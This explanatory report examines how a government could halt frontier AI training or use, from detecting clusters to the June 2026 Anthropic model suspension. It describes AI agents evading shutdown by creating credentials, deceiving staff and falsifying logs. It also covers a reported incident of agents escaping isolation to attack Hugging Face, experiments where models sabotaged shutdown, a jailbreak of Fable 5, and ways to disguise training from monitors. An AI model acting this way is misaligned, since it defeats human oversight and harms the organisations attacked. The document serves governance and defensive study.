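# Stopping a frontier AI training run by government order: what it would take in practice

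## What a stop order would have to stop

A stop order is a binding government instruction to halt the training or use of an artificial intelligence model. Discussion of such orders centers on frontier models, the most capable of their time, which are made by a few companies, most of them American. The United States has no settled procedure for issuing a stop order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None of the forty settled how the parties should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve or when operation may resume. The US government directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was an export control.

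Whatever its legal basis, a stop order takes effect only when someone ends the relevant processes on particular machines. A model in training may occupy a campus that draws as much electricity as a city, while a finished model may need only a few servers to run.

### Training and use

A modern AI model consists of weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network affect one another. Training adjusts the weights using a vast number of examples. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and suitable hardware can then run the model. A frontier training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce one of the most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs suited to AI computation. Post-training then refines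 the model with more examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for desirable outputs.

The accelerators exchange results constantly, so developers connect them with a fast network to form a cluster that works on one job. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, defined a computing cluster as machines with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The largest sites are far above that minimum. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the computing equipment at New Carlisle, a site Anthropic uses, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for San Diego.

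During a run, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state from which training can resume. A full checkpoint holds the weights and the optimizer state, extra numbers that training needs to resume smoothly. Copies therefore accumulate long before the model is finished. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training spreads many instances of the weights over many chips and leaves numerous checkpoints behind. Each copy is small by data center standards. The weights of the leading openly downloadable models take up about one terabyte and fit on a single ordinary drive.

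Serving, or inference, means running a trained model to produce outputs. Developers serve models to customers and also use them internally, including models they have not released. Internal deployment is harder for outsiders to see, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the areas the public and officials know least about. Serving also needs much less hardware than training. Barnett's figures are 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model and a single cluster of only a few GPUs to run it. But serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once as research assistants, again takes large clusters, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes. Those clusters give a government something to act on.

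Training and use are separate targets because stopping one does not stop the other. When a developer ends a run, the last checkpoint still exists and may already be a capable model, and switching off a service does not stop its successor from being trained elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats the abilities to restrict training, post-training and inference as distinct capacities, and observes that controls on training become much less relevant once a dangerous model exists.

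American bills differ on whether a shutdown includes training. SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which covered the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, lists actions that all concern use: stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the technology down. It does not name training. It also applies only to companies that offer a model to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would not cover a developer that kept its models entirely to itself.

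In reinforcement learning, training and inference happen together on the same cluster. The model must produce outputs that can be scored, so some machines run it while others update its weights. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes post-training software in which the training machines send new weights to "rollout engines" that are generating text. The operator chooses whether requests in progress end, continue across the update, or roll back and resume on the new weights. On a literal reading, an order to stop all inference would stall such a run. An order to stop training would have to cover the machines generating text, even though their work looks like serving.

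### The parties between a government and the chips

Some developers own their computing hardware and others rent it. When the hardware is rented, a government trying to stop a training run faces several companies, each controlling a different part of the operation. The developer starts and ends jobs. A cloud provider or other hardware owner controls the machines through a control plane, the software that starts, stops and isolates them. A data center operator runs the building, including its cooling, doors and backup power. Network carriers connect the site to the outside, and a utility supplies electricity unless the site generates its own.

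The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has nearly all of these parties. Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, reports that Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, and Crusoe builds the facility. Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI uses it, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The electricity comes from the grid and from natural gas plants on the site. An official who wanted to halt a run there could approach OpenAI, Oracle, the operator of the buildings or the suppliers of power, and each could do something different.

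Other sites have shorter chains. Epoch AI lists Meta as both owner and user of its Prometheus site. Amazon owns New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses it. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, whose owner, SpaceXAI, is a competing developer. A company that both owns and uses a site can act quickly, but if it refuses, the government has no separate landlord or cloud provider to turn to. A longer chain gives the government more places to intervene, but also more parties to reach, some of whom know little about what the machines are doing.

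Perez similarly identifies six places to intervene in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different parties control these places, and a halt at any one of them does not stop the whole system. Regulators cannot intervene at them directly, and none of the instruments Perez surveyed covers the servers, the chips or the electricity.

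Epoch AI notes that developers may use the same data center to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Anyone who can stop the training only by shutting down the whole building will also stop the experiments and cut off the customers.

### The escalation ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most systematic account of who could act and in what order. It sets out six steps, from the most precise to the most costly.

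| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company deploying the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
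| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centers | Many private parties must act, one missed path is enough to defeat the effort, and legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electric grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system reaches computers abroad |

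Cutting grid power becomes relevant only when the earlier steps have failed, which Colgan and colleagues think could happen in four ways. The developer may refuse for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is operating on its own. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four at once by deceiving staff and falsifying logs, so Colgan and colleagues argue that the combination would not take extraordinary bad luck.

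In the paper's hypothetical example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. Step 2 fails because the agent keeps creating new credentials, so no one has a complete list of them. Step 3 fails because the original developer has no operational control over the adapted copy. The scenario shows how an ordinary licensing contract can leave the developer unable to carry out its step, though it isn't evidence of how likely such an event is. The paper concludes that the last step, cutting the power, probably wouldn't solve the problem either, because US officials could not lawfully do it fast enough.

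Colgan and colleagues wrote about models in use, and most of the steps are different for a training run. Detection depends on whether officials know what a large, conspicuous site is computing. Shutting down the model means ending a job that the developer itself scheduled, and hardly any other site has enough accelerators to continue it. Cutting outside network links is much less effective, since a run within one cluster sends most of its traffic over the internal network and may continue. A run that spans several distant sites is more vulnerable to network cuts. Loss of power ends the computation, but the checkpoints remain in storage.

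These advantages for the government depend on training being concentrated in large clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that developers might one day train models over a peer-to-peer network with no obvious point of intervention. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on training across separate clusters.

### Who is on the other end of the order

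A stop order can be routine or nearly impossible to carry out, depending on whether the developer is willing to comply. If it is, even while objecting, the order still has to reach people with the right access, and they have to understand what it covers and find every job and copy within its scope. An unwilling developer may delay, go to court or conceal part of its work. The government then has to turn to the cloud provider, the operator, the carriers or the utility, and it can't use the early steps of the ladder, which depend on the developer's cooperation.

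The remaining case is a system that its developer cannot control. Perez describes an incident in July 2026 that came close to this. During an internal test with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI would presumably have ended the activity at once had it known, but during those four days it would not have been clear whom to order to stop.

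Laboratory evidence on whether models resist shutdown is mixed. Perez cites experiments on thirteen models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. But those setups were artificial, and models often suspect that they are being tested. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehavior measured. Perez also points out that a model's output does nothing until conventional software executes it, and that an operator can halt that software by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

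A stop order helps only where an operator controls the program. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis think shutting down a system is relatively straightforward while it remains inside data centers, but may be infeasible once it has spread across personal computers.

### What counts as a successful stop

One measure of success is the time from the government's decision to the end of the last process the order covers. The tolerable delay depends heavily on what is being stopped. A few more hours add little to a training run that lasts months, but an agent that is breaking into hospitals can do serious damage in that time. The bills don't specify a number of hours. SB 1047 asked for the capability to shut down "promptly", and the Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve evidence, notify users and confirm that they have carried out the order "as soon as practicable".

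It is harder to establish that a stop is complete than that it is fast. Powerful systems run across many machines, so "[t]here's no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Stopping training completely would mean ending every job that continues the run, including jobs on the serving machines in a reinforcement learning setup. If the order also covered use, it would require stopping every copy within its scope, whether customers or the developer's own staff were using it. Perez notes that even this would not undo the messages an agent has sent, the payments it has made or the records it has changed, and that instructions it has already issued may still go through.

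A stop order would also have to account for surviving copies, because a halted model can start again wherever someone holds the weights and enough hardware. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, because a developer can show that it erased the copies it declared but cannot prove that no others exist. However, the Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights and the system's records after an order, and investigators would need both. Whether preserved copies undermine the order depends on where they are and who can run them.

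Finally, a government may want to be able to undo the stop. It would then order a pause, which keeps everything needed to resume the run, rather than a termination, which removes it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis say a halt should, among other things, be reversible once developers can show that continuing is safe. An order based on mistaken evidence would also do far less harm if the run could restart from its last checkpoint. But that checkpoint could also be used to restart the run in secret, so a government that chooses a pause has to guard the checkpoint for as long as the pause lasts.

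## How governments learn where and when training runs happen

Before officials can order anyone to stop a training run, they need to know where the large clusters are, which developer uses each one, and what job is running there now. The locations of many of the largest clusters are public, but who uses them is often a commercial secret, and few people outside the developer know what a cluster is computing on a given day. A cooperative developer could provide all this information at once, but otherwise officials have to combine several partial sources.

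| Source | Where are the clusters? | Who uses them? | What is running now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reporting laws | No | They identify developers, but not the clusters each one uses | No |
| Voluntary testing agreements | No | No | They show only that a model is close to release |
| Chip sales records | Partly, through delivery addresses | They show owners, but not tenants | No |
| Permits and grid connection records | Yes | Sometimes | No |
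| Satellite images | Yes, above about 10 megawatts | Rarely | No |
| Cloud providers' customer records | Yes, for their own sites | Yes | Partly |
| Power and chip measurements | Only at sites officials already know | No | They can separate training from serving |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### What developers have to report

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the US federal government, along with their cybersecurity and risk management practices, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

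California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the same figure, 10²⁶ operations, to decide which companies have safety duties, but starting a run does not trigger a report under their laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers a company as soon as it has "initiated the training" of a model that it intends to take past the threshold. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time it releases the model. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. None of these provisions requires it to announce a run or say where the run is taking place.

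The most informative of California's duties may be the one that covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. An official who read one might learn that a powerful unreleased model existed, but the training run that produced it would probably be over by then.

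New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes closer to advance notice. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately held, its ownership. From the same date, Illinois's SB 315 requires a similar statement that also gives the company's principal place of business and its Illinois addresses. Developers renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Because the filings describe the company and not each model it trains between renewals, they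 would help officials work out whom to contact but not which training run to stop.

Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can see whatever materials are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, so they might learn a lot about past runs. But they check compliance after the fact, and the state receives a redacted copy of their report.

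The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption, according to *VERA* (2026), a paper about software for assessing AI systems under the act. Those totals show how large a run was, but they don't identify the cluster used.

Federal arrangements in the United States are now voluntary and begin near the end of a model's development. In 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with frontier developers to test models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). An executive order of June 2, 2026 built on these agreements by asking developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them (R&D World, 2026). A classified test of hacking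 ability determines which models qualify. Regular contact could give officials a sense of what each developer is working on, but developers have nothing to submit for testing while a model is still in training or if they keep it for internal use.

### Finding the clusters

Because developers don't have to say where they train, officials have to start from the hardware. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so sales records offer the broadest count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million AI accelerators worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of accelerators have no known owner, enough for several large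 clusters.

Knowing who owns chips doesn't reveal where they are, however, since a company may spread them over many buildings. Manufacturers and distributors know where they deliver chips, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through these suppliers. But they believe there isn't even a working prototype of a chip that can securely report its own location.

Large sites are also visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Analysts first find candidate sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images, and then look for permits. Air quality permits, which cover diesel generators and gas turbines, are especially useful because the applications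 often list the number and capacity of the machines. The analysts estimate how much power the computers use by counting the cooling units and their fans and calculating how much heat the equipment could remove.

These estimates are fairly good. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The method can also go badly wrong. Analysts initially misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and arrived at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts. A standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of accelerators but has no obvious fans outside.

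On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The missing capacity is not all secret, since the database consists mostly of large, recent sites in the United States. Epoch AI acknowledges that many smaller sites, below 100 megawatts, could add up to a significant amount. Coverage of China is poor, with only three Chinese sites out of 86 in the data, according to Globaïa's *The Build-out*. A government could supplement the public evidence with confidential utility records and its own satellites. It would have some time to do so, since even the fastest large projects take more than a few months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest take just under two years to go from empty land to operation.

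Detection becomes much harder below about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a small building. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at a tenth of a megawatt the facility fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study with few small sites, so intelligence agencies may well do better. It also applies only to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing a cluster of even 100,000 accelerators would be difficult, but they don't rule it out.

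Electricity records also give officials only limited evidence of what a site's computers are doing. A utility can easily spot a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power day and night. Officials could ask customers what they use the power for, although legal action blocked a US survey of cryptocurrency miners. A utility learns how much power a data center will need from its application to connect, but can't tell from that figure whether the computers will train a model or serve one to users.

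### Learning who uses a cluster

A government with a complete map of the data centers might still not know where each developer trains. Many developers rent their hardware, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a given site is often secret, so its database marks some owners and users as only likely or speculative. The cloud provider knows who pays for the machines, and customer identification rules can require it to keep a record, but it may not know how the customer uses them.

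The people who schedule training jobs know where and when they run. SB 53 prohibits a developer from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to send monthly updates to employees who report a concern anonymously within the company. Employees there may also use the attorney general's hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

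These protections were written for warnings about danger, so they may not help an official who only wants to know whether a run has started, since a lawful run is not in itself a violation. In Illinois, the protected employees are those who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who operates the cluster. Barnett and colleagues rate both whistleblower channels and espionage as technically ready to use. Either could reveal a project's name, location and schedule, which no satellite can. But a government can't count on having a source with access when it needs one, and a small facility has fewer employees who might become one.

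### Telling training from serving

Measurements of the hardware might show whether it is training or serving a model, without revealing the model or the data. Both run inputs through the model in a forward pass, but training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and then an optimizer step, which updates the weights. These extra steps change the pattern of electricity use, memory activity and network traffic.

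*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers using power, network bandwidth and the activity of processors and memory identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that numerical precision can reliably separate training from serving, because developers have also trained large models at low precision. They think monitoring changes to the weights in memory is more promising but would take up to three years to develop.

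An operator might disguise training to avoid a stop order, and researchers have begun to test ways of detecting it. Rahman and Tajdari took readings that Nvidia accelerators already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs of training, serving models and unrelated work on nine types of GPU. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate and mistook about 3% of the other work for training. If that rate held at a site where 100,000 accelerators were all serving models, a single check would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them, so an inspector would need to combine many readings.

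Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 families of disguise, each time testing the classifier on one it had not encountered. It detected 15 of the 20 at least 90% of the time, but accuracy on the hardest cases ranged from 43% to 87%. The largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs. More importantly, the operator controls the equipment that produces the readings, so the results apply to an uncooperative operator only if the hardware prevents anyone from altering or replacing the readings. Such protection is not yet available.

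An inspector's own sensor avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the brief dip in power caused by the optimizer's update. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. Tested on each disguise after training on the others, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth in 48% to 88% of recordings, or at least 98% with an added rule that checks for the dip.

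Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that departed from it, rather than learning what training looks like. In a day of testing on one H200, this method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It depends on an accurate initial recording. Omitting a declared task causes constant alarms, so the inspector at least knows something is wrong, but if the operator tampers with the recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure. Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than frontier models.

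A government could hardly fit a probe to every accelerator in a large cluster, so in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a signal in the electricity supply of a whole site. In ordinary large-scale training, all the accelerators calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power falls by roughly 30% during each exchange, so the whole site's demand rises and falls regularly. Serving a model to users doesn't produce this pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

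The method follows this rhythm even when its pace drifts. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, it detected at least 96% of runs in five-minute observations, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the work done between updates defeated the detector. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, this kind of variation also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

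All the power traces in that study were simulated, since facility-scale measurements are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they built the model of serving themselves and did not check it against real traces. Some legitimate work, such as processing requests in bulk or running servers that only read prompts, also has a regular rhythm. Energy storage between the accelerators and the meter might smooth the signal away. The method is promising for a site that has agreed to a meter, and inspectors might use it again after a stop, but nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier cluster.

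### The size of a large run

A simple calculation shows how much of this evidence a frontier run would leave. Suppose that a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in the state laws, and has 100,000 accelerators that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. That speed is about half the theoretical peak of an H100 at the 8-bit precision that Epoch AI believes most frontier runs use. Together, the accelerators perform

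100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ operations a second,

so the run takes

10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

A training run's power needs can be estimated from the power its servers draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard, Campos and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which an H100 server, which holds eight accelerators, drew a peak of 8.4 kilowatts and was rated for 10.2. That is 1.05 to 1.28 kilowatts per accelerator. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment and a further 20% to 40% for cooling and the rest of the building, which brings the total to about 1.4 to 2 kilowatts. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, 100,000 accelerators need 150 to 200 megawatts.

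This is 15 to 20 times the size at which satellites reliably detect a data center, and if the accelerators train in step, their power demand would swing by tens of megawatts about once a second. A run of this size would therefore be difficult to hide physically. But it would need only about as much power as one building at Abilene, and on a campus with several such buildings, satellite images couldn't show which one was training a model, or whether any of them was.

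A larger cluster also gives governments less time to learn about a run. A gigawatt would power 500,000 to 670,000 of these accelerators, which could finish the same run in about 17 to 23 days if they worked together as efficiently. The run could then start and end between two of the quarterly summaries that developers send to California.

### Runs that are harder to recognize

The calculation assumes one cluster doing one kind of work. If the developer divided the 100,000 accelerators equally among five sites, each site would use 30 to 40 megawatts and still be visible from above, but it would not stand out among modern data centers. With 20 sites, each would use 7.5 to 10 megawatts, around the point where satellite detection becomes unreliable. If different cloud providers owned the sites, none of them would see the full run. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that providers could still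 detect a divided run, but each provider would have to recognize training on its own machines. If the sites did not update the model in step, they might not produce the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues looked for in their tests, which covered only synchronized training.

During reinforcement learning, the machines that generate text for scoring run only forward passes, so a detector that looks for the optimizer's update would classify them as serving even though they are part of a training run. The state laws count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward the 10²⁶ threshold, but someone outside the company would need the developer's records to add up the total.

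Smaller runs may escape notice. With the same figures for speed and power, a 10-megawatt site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six to eight months. A large cluster could finish a much smaller run before officials had time to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals for international agreements that would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The 100,000 accelerators in the example would finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours.

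## How an order is delivered: the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that were already on the market. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The models were shut down worldwide about a day after the first report of a problem. The episode is the nearest thing to a real-world test of a stop order, although it concerned access to finished models and not a training run.

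Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use for hacking. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company says that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

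### From the first report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a host of its models, told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. According to Herrera and Nolan, the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

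Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also damaged officials' trust by sharing an earlier Mythos model with about 50 organizations that were not on a list the administration had approved. Officials therefore had concerns before the day of the order, and a case without that history might take longer.

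The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received on Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. Eastern call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government demanded that the company fix the jailbreak or remove the models, and that it had never before indicated that it considered Fable 5 a threat. On either account, officials first made a demand by telephone, and Anthropic did not comply.

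The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 p.m. The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Users lost access at about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call and four and a half hours after the written order arrived.

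The engineering may have taken much less than the nine hours, which also include negotiation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues were still arguing their case with officials after they learned that the export rules were coming.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic complied but objected to the grounds for the order. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

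After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic gave a fuller account. The Amazon researchers had used the technique to find several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending a system would normally ask. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

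Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his agency had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in another part of the department.

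The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this particular jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But an administration official told Axios that the government treated Mythos as a threat because it surpassed other models, which suggests that officials were also worried about what a later, broader jailbreak might release. Tests on older models can't show what that would be.

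Kessler's testimony also helps explain how the department moved so fast. The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that imposes an export license requirement on one company. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they don't have to approve these letters. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place.

### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

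US officials treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled model as an export, even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. Its other models stayed online.

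The order expressly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reports that this affected the company immediately, because many of its foreign-born workers need access to its models. Taken literally, the restriction would have barred foreign engineers from accessing the model whose safeguards the government wanted the company to repair.

However, Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to stop running the models or to secure the weights, and nothing in the published descriptions of the letter would have prevented American employees from using the models internally. Similar wording would remove some of the people working on a training run without stopping the accelerators. An official who wants to stop the computation has to say so in the order and specify which jobs and copies it covers.

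The case also shows that whether an order's effect stays narrow depends on the controls the developer already has. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, the same letter would have had a much smaller effect. Officials drafting an order to halt one model or one kind of use would need to know whether the developer can halt it without halting everything else.

### How the suspension ended

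Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. The company then worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

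Access returned in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government approved Mythos 5 on June 26 for a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and said it would do the same as quickly as possible on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

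The letter that lifted the controls listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The June 12 order had not specified conditions for ending the suspension either, so Anthropic and the government had to negotiate them while the models were offline.

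### What carries over to a training run

Officials could easily reach Anthropic's leaders by telephone on a Friday morning, because it is an American company that had been working with several federal agencies for weeks. They could presumably reach the same people about a training run. Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and the company complied only after it received a written order backed by penalties, even though some lawyers doubted that the order was valid.

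That precedent may make later requests more effective. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after the government asked it to, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his agency has tools to limit the spread of their models. Neither example involved abandoning a training run in progress, which could waste months of a developer's work.

The timing of the June suspension is harder to apply to a training run. A developer can withdraw a public service by refusing requests, leaving the weights and machines as they are. To halt a training run, it has to end a job across a large cluster and decide what to do with the checkpoints. The June case doesn't show how long either step would take.

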